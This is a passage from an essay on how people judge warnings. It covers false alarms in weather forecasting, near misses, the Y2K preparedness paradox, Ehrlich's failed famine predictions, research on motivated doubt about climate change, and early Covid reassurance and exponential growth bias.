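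American forecasters set out to reduce false alarms, and gave people less notice of tornadoes as a result. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that the average notice fell from 15 minutes in 2011 to eight minutes in 2015. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and short notice caused about the same number of casualties. If they were right, the reduction in false alarms was not worth the lost notice.

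### Salting the roads

In a laboratory, researchers can control how many false alarms people get. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked people to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reports that the experiment used 354 students and 60 imaginary nights. Salting cost $1,000 of play money. Leaving the roads unsalted cost nothing on a mild night and $5,000 on a freezing one, so salting made sense whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

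Each night, a computer recommended salt to the students if the chance of frost was at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on their group. All the groups had the same weather, with frost on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Chance of frost at which the computer advised salt | Nights it advised salt | Share that were false alarms | Frosts it failed to warn of | Trust (1 to 6) | Influence on decisions (1.00 = none) |
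|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust rose as false alarms fell, a small cry-wolf effect. But the most cautious and the least cautious computers both had little influence. The least cautious one gave the fewest false alarms but missed 11 frosts, so students had good reason to stop relying on it. Even the computer with the best possible rule, which advised salt at a 20% chance of frost, was wrong in nearly two thirds of its recommendations. A good adviser will give many false alarms when precautions cost much less than the disasters they prevent.

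Reducing false alarms from 64% to 60% made no reliable difference to how students behaved, but telling them the chance of frost along with the advice did. At the 20% setting, the computer's influence rose from 1.11 to 1.20, and the students made better decisions. Someone who hears "a 30% chance of frost" has less reason to feel misled by a mild night than someone who hears only "salt the roads".

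These students had nothing to fear from a frozen road, so their loss of trust looks more like learning from experience than like Janis and Feshbach's defensive avoidance. But the false-alarm rates ranged only from 53% to 68%, so we can't tell from them how people would respond to a warner who is wrong 99 times in 100.

### Near misses

Some warnings are followed by a near miss, as when a river rises to someone's doorstep and then goes down again. Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin define a near miss as an event that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not. In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), they argued that hearing about past near misses can lead people to underestimate a hazard's risk and so protect themselves less.

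Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, then tested how people's interpretation of a near miss affects their later decisions. They used several imagined situations, such as a household in the path of a hurricane. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur underestimated the danger the next time and took more risks.

Dillon calls this a resilient near miss, because people take it as a sign that their house or town can cope. In a vulnerable near miss, they see a disaster that almost happened. People were more likely to take precautions when they were told how the event nearly caused harm than when they were given information that suggested resilience. The same flood can be described as "the water stopped at the doorstep, so we're fine here" or "another inch and it would have been in the kitchen."

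Tinsley and colleagues call the drop in perceived danger illegitimate, and it is if the escape was pure luck. When a storm turns away at the last minute, the owner of a house on the coast learns nothing about her roof. But if the storm hits and the roof holds, she has reason to worry a little less about the next storm of the same strength. Real near misses often involve both luck and some evidence that the protection works.

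Dillon thinks that near misses mainly change how bad people expect a disaster to be, rather than how likely they think it is. If so, people aren't only losing trust in the forecaster. The woman by the river might trust the council's forecast as much as ever but no longer imagine that a flood could do her much harm. In the terms of Witte's model, she would see the threat as less severe but herself as equally susceptible to it. When a near miss can be read as either a warning or a reassurance, someone who wants reassurance can easily choose the second reading, as Kunda's account would predict. But these experiments varied how the near miss was described, not how much people wanted reassurance, so they show only that both readings are available.

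### The year-2000 bug

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. If the town raises the riverbank after the council's letter and the kitchen stays dry, the woman may decide the council panicked. This is an example of the preparedness paradox, in which more effective prevention leaves less evidence that it was needed.

The usual example is the year-2000 computer bug. Programmers had long saved memory by storing only the last two digits of the year, so many computers would have taken 2000 for 1900. In the 1990s engineers warned that banks, power stations and hospitals might fail when the date changed. By the usual estimates, governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars finding and repairing the faulty code. When the new year came, very little happened. A few faults got through, including one at a hospital in Sheffield, where a computer miscalculated the ages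 of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The quiet new year in 2000 was about as likely if the Y2K repairs had worked as if there had been little to repair, so it should hardly have changed anyone's mind about whether the warnings were justified. Many people nevertheless concluded that they had been a false alarm.

Places that prepared less for the Y2K bug are better evidence of whether the work was needed. The Australian economist John Quiggin and other critics pointed out that countries such as Italy, and many small businesses, had done much less than large American and British organisations and had come through about as well. They argued that it would have been cheaper to leave most systems alone and repair the ones that failed. Engineers who had worked on the problem, such as Martyn Thomas in Britain, replied that they had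 found serious faults in testing and removed them. The late starters could also buy corrected products that others had paid to develop, and many of them relied less on old custom-written software.

Both sides are probably partly right, because they are mostly answering different questions. The engineers have good evidence that some of the faults were dangerous, and the critics have fairly good evidence that much of the money was spent on faults that could have waited.

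### How far a bad record should count

Suppose that the woman thinks half of the council's flood warnings come true. She holds this view about as firmly as if she had seen two come true and two fail. The council then issues four more warnings, and the river stays within its banks each time. She now has the equivalent of two hits in eight:

*expected hit rate = (2 + 0) / (4 + 4) = 25%*

Her neighbour also starts at 50%, but his estimate is based on 20 hits and 20 misses. Because he started with more evidence, the same four false alarms should lower his estimate only to 20/44, or about 45%.

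Even if the woman is right to believe the next warning less, she should not necessarily ignore it. If sandbags cost £100 and would save her £500 of damage, they are worth buying whenever the chance of a flood is above 20%, and she faces a 25% chance.

Her sum also depends on counting the right warnings. Suppose the four failures came from a man at the market who predicts floods from the behaviour of his geese, rather than from the council. The council's record would still be two out of four. If she combined his record with the council's, she would get 25% again, but this time it would be a mistake. She would make a similar mistake if she counted warnings as failures in years when a new flood barrier kept the water out.

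A tally of hits and false alarms cannot show whether warnings of human extinction are well founded. Suppose somebody issues the same warning in ten worlds, and it comes true in three. The people in the other seven each record a false alarm, but nobody is left in the first three to record anything. Every living audience therefore has a record of no hits, just as it would if the warning had been groundless in all ten. A sceptic who says that every past prediction of the end of the world has failed is correct, but no living person could have observed anything else.

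This removes one argument against such warnings, but it doesn't make them more credible. Some philosophers would keep part of that argument, because they think people who repeatedly survive supposedly deadly dangers do learn something from surviving. People who warn of extinction also often predict smaller events along the way, which an audience can live to check.

### Ehrlich's famines

Sceptics cite Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, more readily than any other failed prophet, and lately they have cited him against warnings about AI as well. His book *The Population Bomb* (1968) made predictions that people could check. It opened with the claim that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Terrible famines struck Bangladesh, Ethiopia and other places that decade, but they killed far fewer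 people than he had predicted. Farmers planted new high-yielding kinds of wheat and rice, and the world's population has grown from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to more than 8 billion.

The preparedness paradox is a weak defence of Ehrlich's forecast. He had written that the deaths would come despite any emergency programmes, and the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had begun the work that led to the new wheat more than 20 years before the book appeared. In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals, adjusted for inflation, would rise over the next ten years. All five fell, and he sent Simon a cheque. In 2009 he and his wife Anne defended the book for drawing attention to population and the environment, and wrote that perhaps its most serious flaw was that it was too optimistic about the future.

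A listener should count these failed predictions against Ehrlich, and probably against anyone who reasons as he did, by assuming that the population will keep growing while the food supply barely grows. She learns much less from them about a virologist or an engineer who is worried about something else for other reasons.

Ehrlich is also only one case, and sceptics chose him because he was wrong. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. They were right, and governments agreed to phase the gases out, so people have no famous catastrophe to associate with the warning.

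## Climate change: group loyalty, disliked remedies and frightening messages, 2006 to 2024

Nearly all climate scientists agree that human activity has caused recent global warming, but much of the public does not. *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (Stoetzer and Zimmermann, 2024) cites a 2019 survey in which 30% of American adults said that humans have only a partial role in climate change, and another 20% said that humans have little or no role.

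Researchers have suggested several motives for this doubt. People may be loyal to a group that rejects the science, dislike the remedies, want an excuse for their own emissions, or find the warnings too frightening to accept. A well-known study supports or challenges each idea, but honest doubt could also explain many of the results.

### Knowledge and group loyalty

One simple explanation is that people don't understand the science. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy*, tested this on a representative sample of 1,540 American adults. They asked people to rate the risk from climate change between 0 and 10. They also tested scientific knowledge, with questions such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, with 14 word problems. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10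 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. (The ball costs 5 cents, although many people think of 10 first.)

People who did well on these tests worried very slightly less about the climate, whereas they should have worried more if ignorance were the main problem. The correlation with worry was −0.05 for scientific knowledge and −0.09 for numeracy, where 0 means no connection and −1 a perfect inverse one.

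People's values made far more difference. "Hierarchical individualists", who accept differences of rank and dislike government interference, rated the risk at 3.15 on average, while "egalitarian communitarians", who want more equality and collective responsibility, rated it at 7.4. The gap was wider among people with high test scores. Egalitarian communitarians who scored well worried a little more than the rest of their group, and hierarchical individualists who scored well worried a little less than the rest of theirs. Opinions about nuclear power followed the same pattern.

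Kahan's explanation is identity-protective cognition, in which people fit their beliefs about facts to those of their groups because they could lose their place by disagreeing. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City might lose his friends at work if he says that climate change worries him, and an English professor in Boston might lose hers if she calls it a hoax. Neither person's belief can change the climate, so it is in their own interest to agree with their friends. Kahan and colleagues suggested that people who are good at science and maths are better at finding evidence for whatever their friends think. But if everyone does this, the country can't agree on a danger that everyone faces.

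Kahan and colleagues called this interpretation provisional and said it needed experiments. The correlations between test scores and worry were 0.08 in one group and −0.12 in the other, so the scores accounted for roughly 1% of the differences in worry within each group. Honest people can also come to disagree more as they learn more. Ana and Ben, who differed only over how easily experts take alarm, disagreed much more after five warnings than after one. People who follow science have probably heard more warnings than others have, and more replies to those warnings from people they trust.

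The best-known experiment on the idea is in Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. Participants saw the results of an invented study and had to say what they meant. For some the study was about a skin cream, and for others it was about gun control. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of the gun-control task:

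| | Cities where crime rose | Cities where crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with gun control (about 75%) and in 107 of the 128 cities without it (about 84%), so the cities with gun control did better. Gun control looks harmful only if one compares the raw counts, 223 and 107. Other participants saw the table with its labels switched, which reversed the correct answer.

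Numerate people did much better than others when the table was about skin cream. When it was about guns, people's answers divided along political lines, and the most numerate were the most divided. One possible reason resembles what Ditto and Lopez saw with their saliva tests. A numerate opponent of gun control glances at the table above, sees the answer he hoped for and stops. A numerate supporter sees an answer she dislikes, checks the sums and finds that her first reading was wrong. People who can't do the sums get no benefit from checking. However, the supporter might also check because the answer surprised her, as a careful person should.

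Other researchers have had trouble getting the same result. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people's politics affected their answers but that numeracy didn't strengthen this effect. When participants had to consider competing readings of the data first, the more numerate were more likely than others to choose a correct answer that went against their beliefs. The Cultural Cognition Project questioned whether the study was a convincing replication, and the original researchers argued that failures to replicate might come from small, unrepresentative samples. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, tried again with a plan published in advance. Later researchers disagree about whether to call the outcome mixed or a failure.

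Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, answered the complaint about samples. They gave the task, using five political topics, to 2,355 people from a national panel that one of the original researchers had agreed was representative enough. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics, but numeracy helped them about equally whether or not it did. On gun control, the original topic, the less numerate half showed a political bias of about 19 points and the more numerate half about 2, although the difference between the halves could have been due to chance.

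This is strong evidence against the idea that good reasoners are generally more partisan, but it doesn't rule out a partisan motive. After Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for what people already believed about each topic, people still did about 8 points better when the answer suited their politics. A short questionnaire can't capture all of people's prior beliefs, but some of that effect may well come from loyalty.

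None of their five topics was climate change. The only independent team they count as reproducing Kahan's effect was Australian, and it tested the effect on the risk from climate change. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024) tested it on that subject again by asking people to judge two invented studies. Participants favoured the study that fitted their attitudes, and numerate people were better at telling the two studies apart. The results were too uncertain to show whether numeracy changed how strongly people favoured their own side. So Kahan could still be right about climate change in particular, although it is hard to see why clever people would protect their identities on that issue and not on guns or immigration.

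### Disliking the remedy

Solution aversion means doubting a problem because one dislikes the proposed remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed this as a reason American conservatives doubt climate science. Troy Campbell told VICE News that the effect depends on a person's own ideology and has little to do with belonging to a group or party. This theory differs from Kahan's because it would apply even to a free-market enthusiast with no group to be loyal to.

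Campbell and Kay first found that people who expected climate policies to damage the economy were more sceptical about climate change. This is weak evidence that dislike of the policies caused the scepticism, because people who think the problem is imaginary will naturally think that money spent on it is wasted. So they ran an experiment in which participants read a statement about global warming from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, together with a remedy. According to figures that The NESS, a science blog, quotes from the study, 22% of Republicans agreed with the science when the remedy was government regulation, and 55% did when it was friendly to the free market. Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) gives the shares as 17% and 64%, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the difference is very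 large in both accounts.

The other experiments were meant to show that the effect isn't confined to conservatives or to the climate. In one, Republicans with strong free-market views were more willing to accept a health charity's claims about air pollution if the remedy suited those views. In another, supporters of gun control, who are mostly liberals, were the ones sceptical about the problem of violence by intruders in people's homes. "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem," Campbell said in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014).

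At first, this seems to be the kind of evidence that most research on motive lacks, because a carbon tax has no bearing on whether the planet is warming.

But people can infer something about who is warning them from the proposed remedy. Suppose a heating engineer says your boiler is about to fail and you should buy a new one from her. You'd be right to wonder whether she says this to everybody. A Republican who reads about global warming next to a call for regulation may likewise suspect that the warning comes from people who already wanted more regulation and would have found a reason for it whether or not the planet was warming. He is then in Ben's position and should hardly change his mind. If the warning appears next to a call for new technology and free markets, he has less reason to be suspicious.

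Some people who had just read a case for regulation may also have said they disagreed with the science as a way of voting against the regulation. A better experiment might have a well-known free-market economist announce, with obvious regret, that the problem needs regulation. If Republicans still doubted the science, we could be more confident that the remedy was the cause.

No independent team seems to have published a direct repeat of the 2014 experiment. *Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025) reports four new experiments, but two of the three researchers also ran the original, and they studied how important people think an issue is rather than what they believe about it. They found that the remedy attached to an issue can make liberals and conservatives disagree about the issue's importance, partly because some people assume one party can gain only if the other loses.

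In the closest test by other researchers, McCright, Charters and colleagues (2015) presented action on climate change in four attractive ways, including as an economic opportunity, which ought to appeal to people who worry about its cost. They also showed some participants a message denying climate change, because people hear such messages outside the laboratory. The attractive presentations had little or no effect on what people believed. They differed from Campbell and Kay's free-market remedies, but if changing the remedy can more than double Republican agreement, one would expect the presentations to have had more effect.

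### Excusing one's own conduct

People who accept that flying harms the climate may feel guilty about their holidays, and so may want the scientists to be wrong. Stoetzer and Zimmermann tested whether people deny climate change for this reason. Researchers can make a randomly chosen half of participants feel guilty, whereas they can't randomly assign people to a political party.

They surveyed 4,000 American adults in May and June 2023, matched to the population by age, sex, income, region and education. In the first part, about 800 people learned that $20 would go to a climate charity unless they chose to keep it for themselves. Another 800 or so had $20 to divide between two climate charities and couldn't keep any of it. Then, without having told them it was coming, the researchers asked both groups to guess how many out of 100 climate scientists doubt that humans are the main cause of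 global warming. People could earn up to $4 for an accurate guess. (The researchers paid out on one decision each for a tenth of the participants, chosen at random.)

Someone who has just taken $20 from a climate charity would feel better if many scientists had doubts, so the people who could take the money would be expected to give higher guesses of how many did. Instead, they guessed 33 on average, while the other group guessed 36. That difference could have been chance. The uncertainty range ran from about 5 points lower to less than 1 point higher for those who could take the money, so if the temptation did make people more sceptical on average, the effect was probably small.

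The other two tests also showed no clear difference between the groups. In one, people chose between a video that followed the science and another that played climate change down. About 50% of those who could keep the $20 chose the video that played it down, compared with about 51% of those who couldn't. In the last test, some people knew about the videos before they decided what to do with the money, so they could plan to use one as an excuse. Of these people, 44% kept the $20, compared with 41% of those who didn't know, a difference that could easily have been chance.

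The experiment changed little except the motive. Enough people took the money that an excuse would have been useful. The questions could also detect real differences in opinion. Among people who had no chance to keep the money, Republicans' guesses were 13 points higher than Democrats', and 60% of Republicans chose the video that played climate change down, compared with 39% of Democrats.

Still, one chance to keep $20 is small compared with 30 years of driving to work. Someone who has long needed an excuse probably found one years ago, and would still have it in either group of the experiment. The majority, who turned the money down, may also have felt pleased with themselves and so become more inclined to take the problem seriously. In an unplanned analysis, Stoetzer and Zimmermann found that the median guess was 5 points lower among people who had been free to take the money. This fits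 the idea that the temptation pushed some people towards the science and others away from it, but the evidence is weak.

Stoetzer and Zimmermann offer two explanations for their result. People may not feel guilty enough about harming the climate to need an excuse, or the motive that matters may be group identity, which the experiment didn't test. The University of Bonn (2024) put the second explanation more strongly in its announcement, suggesting that some people partly define themselves by not believing in climate change and don't care what researchers say about it. That is possible, but it restates Kahan's theory, and the experiment's failure to find evidence for one motive isn't evidence for another.

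### Dire messages and a just world

Campaigners have often tried to overcome doubt by describing how terrible a warmer world will be. Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, argued that this can increase doubt instead. Many people like to believe that the world is just and orderly, so that those who do nothing wrong will come to no great harm. A warning that climate change will ruin the lives of innocent children threatens this belief, and Feinberg and Willer thought people might protect it by deciding the warning is false.

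In the first experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, rated how far they agreed with statements about the world being just. Some then read a dire message that offered solutions, and the rest read one that didn't. Among those who strongly believed in a just world, the message with solutions reduced scepticism about global warming and the one without them increased it. This didn't happen among the other students.

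For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 45 people online. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, half of them unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail" and the rest unscrambled ones such as "Often, justice will not prevail". This was supposed to temporarily strengthen or weaken their belief in a just world. The researchers then measured their scepticism and reported that the results again supported their explanation.

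These samples are very small. With about 22 people in each half, an experiment has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if d is about 0.8 or more, which is nearly three times the average effect of a fear appeal. The first experiment had more people, but it tested whether two kinds of people responded differently to the same two messages, which is harder to detect.

Willer, Abeles and colleagues, a team that included both of the original researchers, returned to the question in a replication study, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021). They wrote that psychologists still disagreed about whether dire messages and solutions combine to raise or lower belief. Tannenbaum and colleagues, drawing on a much larger collection of experiments, found no audience in which fear reliably backfires, though few of those experiments were about the environment.

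If the 2011 result is real, the part about solutions is evidence of motive, as in Campbell and Kay's experiment. It is open to a similar doubt, because people may find a speaker with a plan more competent and so more believable. The part about a just world is weaker evidence of motive. Someone who sincerely thinks that the world is orderly and that good people mostly come out all right will already think any catastrophe unlikely. She should therefore find an apocalyptic message less plausible than other people do, even if she has no motive to reject it.

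### Eleven messages in 63 countries

Another common explanation is that people ignore climate change because it seems to affect other people, far away and many years from now. Psychologists call this psychological distance, and it is related to unrealistic optimism.

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested this idea against ten others in a study of 59,440 people in 63 countries. Experts had suggested the 11 interventions. The researchers measured whether people believed in climate change, supported policies against it, were willing to share information about it, and would do some dull work so that trees would be planted.

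A different intervention worked best on each of the first three measures. Making climate change seem closer raised belief by 2.3%, writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised support for policies by 2.6%, and stirring up negative emotions raised willingness to share information by 12.1%. But none of the 11 interventions got people to do more of the work for the trees, and several led them to do less.

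A frightening message can therefore seem to succeed or fail depending on what one measures. Sharing a post takes a second, and people like to pass on things that upset them. The tree task took effort, and some participants may have felt they had already done enough by reading a message or writing a letter. A campaigner who counts shares might conclude that fear works well, even if nobody did anything afterwards.

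The interventions also had little effect on people who were already sceptical about climate change. This need not be denial, since few of the interventions seem to have given sceptics much new evidence. Being asked to write a letter to the future, for example, gives a person who thinks climate change is very unlikely little reason to change his mind. A fairer test of whether sceptics are stubborn would present them with new evidence.

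Small changes in belief were unlikely to change behaviour much, even among people who already accepted the science. Kahan's remark about the oil worker applies to them too. One person's effort makes almost no difference to the climate, so someone can be sincerely worried and still reasonably decide that an hour of dull work isn't worth it.

### A warm winter in Norway

The sociologist Kari Norgaard studied people who believe the warning and carry on as before. Her first article on the subject, "We Don't Really Want to Know", appeared in 2006. Her book *Living in Denial* (Norgaard, 2011) is about a rural community in western Norway that she calls Bygdaby, where she interviewed residents and observed local life during the unusually warm winter of 2000 to 2001. The first snow came two months late, nobody could go ice fishing, and the ski industry had to spend heavily on artificial snow.

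Newspapers connected the weather to global warming. The residents were well educated and interested in politics, but they didn't write letters to the editor, pressure politicians or use less fossil fuel. The publisher's summary of Norgaard's *Living in Denial* describes global warming in the town as "common knowledge and unimaginable".

In *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, an extract from the book, a high-school student called Ingrid tells Norgaard that "you have the knowledge, but you live in a completely different world." Another resident, Vigdis, says that she often gets afraid, and that the fear goes up and down with how much she thinks about it. She mostly doesn't sit down and think about melting ice, floods and winters that are no different from summers, because she finds it depressing.

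Cohen would have called this implicatory denial, because the residents accepted the facts but refused what might have followed from them. Norgaard calls it socially organised denial, since the whole town took part. In her view, people were following unspoken rules about what to feel and talk about, and the rules also had something to do with politics and money. Norway is a large exporter of oil and gas. In a review, *Living in Denial*, Spencer (2011) stresses that Norgaard didn't blame a lack of information or concern.

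Vigdis says that thinking about climate change hurts. This is fairly direct evidence that she wants to avoid the subject, of a kind that interviews can reveal and most experiments miss. Doubts about the science can't explain her behaviour, because she has none. Her account also fits Witte's model, in which people who see no way to control a danger try to control their fear.

But not thinking about something can also be sensible. Vigdis couldn't stop the ice melting, and being miserable about it would have helped nobody. We don't know how often the people of Bygdaby discussed other distant problems, such as wars or famines abroad. If they seldom mentioned those either, they may just have been talking about their own lives, as most people do. It's also hard to generalise from one winter in one town.

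Norwegians did later make one large change to how they live. Most new cars sold in the country are now electric, after years of tax breaks and other government incentives. Some buyers may never have faced their feelings about the climate and may simply have wanted a good car at a good price, much as the neighbour by the river bought flood insurance because his bank told him to.

### Motive, party and trust

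Much of the doubt about climate change may come from a simple mistake about what scientists think. The people in Stoetzer and Zimmermann's experiment who had no chance to keep the $20 had nothing to excuse, and they could earn money by guessing correctly. On average, they still thought that 36 out of 100 climate scientists doubted that humans were the main cause of warming. The two economists cite studies of the scientific literature that found agreement of 99% or more. Democrats guessed 13 points lower than Republicans, but their average was still probably above 20.

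Anyone who mistakenly believes that a third of the experts disagree has a fair reason to be unsure. Stoetzer and Zimmermann note that political groups opposed to climate laws have often tried to raise doubt about the consensus. In the experiment by McCright and colleagues, a message denying climate change made people, especially conservatives, less likely to believe in it. Someone who hears such a message from a politician or broadcaster she has always trusted may be wrong without wanting to be.

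Druckman and McGrath's argument about trust in different sources therefore accounts for much of the division between the parties, since most Americans know which party says what about the climate. But in Kahan's survey, people's values divided them more than party and political ideology alone would have predicted, so they were presumably also listening to others besides politicians, such as colleagues, churches or neighbours.

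Motive probably adds something, and the 8 points that Stagnaro and colleagues couldn't explain by prior beliefs roughly indicate how much, although they come from other subjects. A man who dislikes taxes may have spent years enjoying a radio host who mocks environmentalists, as Ben enjoyed his stories about foolish experts, and none of these experiments could detect that.

Misplaced trust, then, seems to explain more of the doubt about whether climate change is real than the wish to be reassured does. That wish is easier to find among people who accept the science and would rather not think about it.

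Trust and loyalty are hard to tell apart in practice because they often call for the same response. Kahan and colleagues recommend that people from many different communities explain the science, so that accepting it doesn't feel like joining the other side. If a conservative farmer convinces other farmers that the climate is changing, they may have listened because he is one of them, or because they know from experience that he doesn't exaggerate.

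## Covid: early reassurance, party division and later distrust, 2020 to 2026

People could check warnings about Covid within weeks, whereas climate change unfolds over decades, so few people see a particular warning about it come true or fail. In January 2020 some scientists said that a new virus from Wuhan, China, might spread around the world, and by the end of March it had. Among the first to play down the danger were psychologists, journalists and officials who thought the public was too frightened.

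### Telling people not to panic, January to March 2020

The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. Two days later, an opinion piece in the Anchorage Daily News (2020) attributed the public's fear to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind. The writer recalled Ebola in 2014 and Zika in 2015, and thought such vivid memories make people worry more than they need to. Macmillan Learning's *Ripped from the headlines*, a February blog post for psychology teachers, suggested introducing the same bias by asking students whether the coronavirus or the flu concerned them more.

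The psychologist David DeSteno took a similar view in The New York Times when the United States had 12 confirmed cases. He cited a study of Americans in the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which fear made people think other frightening events, such as another terrorist attack, were more likely.

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor and co-author of *Nudge*, gave a fuller version of the argument in a February column for Bloomberg Opinion. He admitted that nobody yet knew how large the threat was, but wrote that "a lot of people are more scared than they have any reason to be." He blamed probability neglect, the tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be while paying too little attention to how likely it is.

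Sunstein's evidence came from an experiment by Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median person would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. People were far more sensitive to the odds of losing $20, paying $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. Sunstein concluded that a frightening new disease would make people similarly insensitive to the odds. He wrote that most people in North America and Europe didn't need to worry much about catching it, even if travelling to countries with outbreaks such as Italy, and that officials should calm people by telling them how low their risk was.

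But the researchers had told people in the experiment the probability, whereas nobody could tell the public the probability of a pandemic. A writer for the British website UnHerd made this objection at the time, asking how anyone can say that people exaggerate a threat if no one can say how big it is. He added that overreacting to new infections is rational because they can multiply. *Why Overreacting to Coronavirus May Actually Be Rational* (Luscombe, 2020) made the same defence of worried people on 11 March.

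Some of the reassurance was reasonable given the evidence at the time. In the second week of February, an American's chance of catching the virus was tiny, as far as anyone could tell. Ebola and Zika had alarmed people in rich countries and then done them little harm, so anyone judging by recent scares would have thought a disaster unlikely. Estimates of how deadly the virus was also varied widely. The Prindle Institute's *Are We Overreacting?* put the death rate among known patients at 5% in the United States and 0.6% in South Korea. The United States had run only seven tests per million people, and South Korea 1,100. A country that tests only the very ill misses most of its mild cases, so the disease looks deadlier there than it is.

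The comparison with flu was a worse argument, because it compared a flu season that was nearly over with an epidemic that had just begun. In early March, Quartz compared about 3,500 Covid deaths worldwide with 20,000 to 52,000 flu deaths since October in the United States alone, and asked why people were so afraid. The Leiden Psychology Blog called ordinary flu a "much greater threat". But if Covid deaths doubled every week, 3,500 would become 56,000 in four weeks, and the actual count passed 50,000 at the beginning of April.

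Even someone who thought the virus would probably die out had a reason to prepare. Suppose she gave a 90% chance that health authorities would contain it, as they had SARS in 2003, and a 10% chance that it would kill a million Americans. On average, she should then expect 100,000 deaths, more than in an ordinary flu season.

Writers also used the word "panic" loosely. Scientific American's *What's Scarier than the Coronavirus?* described a society "panic-stricken, and obsessed with fear", and mentioned supermarket queues and people stockpiling household goods. But governments advise people to stock up on tinned food in much the same way before a hurricane.

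Politicians of both parties offered reassurance too. On 26 February President Trump said that the country's 15 cases would soon be close to zero. On 2 March Bill de Blasio, the Democratic mayor of New York, encouraged people to go out on the town and recommended a film. Trump had told the journalist Bob Woodward on 7 February that the virus was deadly, and in March he said he liked to play it down to avoid creating a panic. Woodward published the interviews that September. A supporter who stayed calm because Trump seemed calm had trusted someone who was more worried than he let on, which is a different mistake from wishful thinking.

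The commentators are harder to judge, since nobody ran an experiment on them. Psychologists who had spent years explaining why people overreact to rare dangers perhaps applied that explanation to Covid too quickly. But Sunstein seems to have made a bad estimate and soon corrected it. By late March he was arguing in another column that the numbers justified very costly precautions.

On 12 March, the psychologist Gigerenzer (2020) argued in *Why What Does Not Kill Us Makes Us Panic* that people would be less afraid of threats like Covid if they understood risk better. Within two weeks, three other psychologists were testing the effect of teaching people one important part of understanding risk.

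### How 100 cases become 102,400

Exponential growth bias means underestimating a quantity that grows by a constant percentage. Suppose a town has 100 cases of a disease. In one version the number doubles every three days, and in the other it rises by 100 every three days. After *t* days, the totals are

*doubling: 100 × 2^(t/3)*

*adding: 100 + 100 × (t/3)*

| Day | Doubling every 3 days | Adding 100 every 3 days |
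|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 |
| 6 | 400 | 300 |
| 15 | 3,200 | 600 |
| 30 | 102,400 | 1,100 |

The two towns look the same on day 3. Even on day 15, the first town has only about 3% of the cases it will have on day 30. Someone who pictures the second column will think it absurd to close the theatres on day 15, and she would be right if cases grew that way. She will also undervalue measures that only slow the spread. If people in the first town see less of each other and cases double every six days instead of every three, the town will have 3,200 cases on day 30 instead of 102,400.

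Psychologists had known since the 1970s that people underestimate exponential growth. People do this with abstract numbers and when they imagine duckweed spreading over a pond. They do it even when they can earn money by being right, and people who are good at maths aren't immune. Those who understand exponential growth least tend to be especially confident in their forecasts. People make this mistake even when they have little reason to prefer a low answer, so they can badly underestimate an epidemic without wanting it to be small.

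*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) describes three online studies run with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, people guessed how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the past five days. Their average guesses rose almost in a straight line. The guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the whole period by about 46%.

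Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did. Lammers and colleagues connect this with Trump's remarks about how few cases there were, though the link with ideology could have other causes. The guesses for individual days are some evidence against wishful thinking. Conservatives gave higher numbers than liberals for the first three days, when even the liberals' numbers may have been too high. People who wanted the virus to be harmless would presumably have given low numbers throughout. It seems more likely that conservatives had followed the count less closely and guessed a slower rise from what they remembered.

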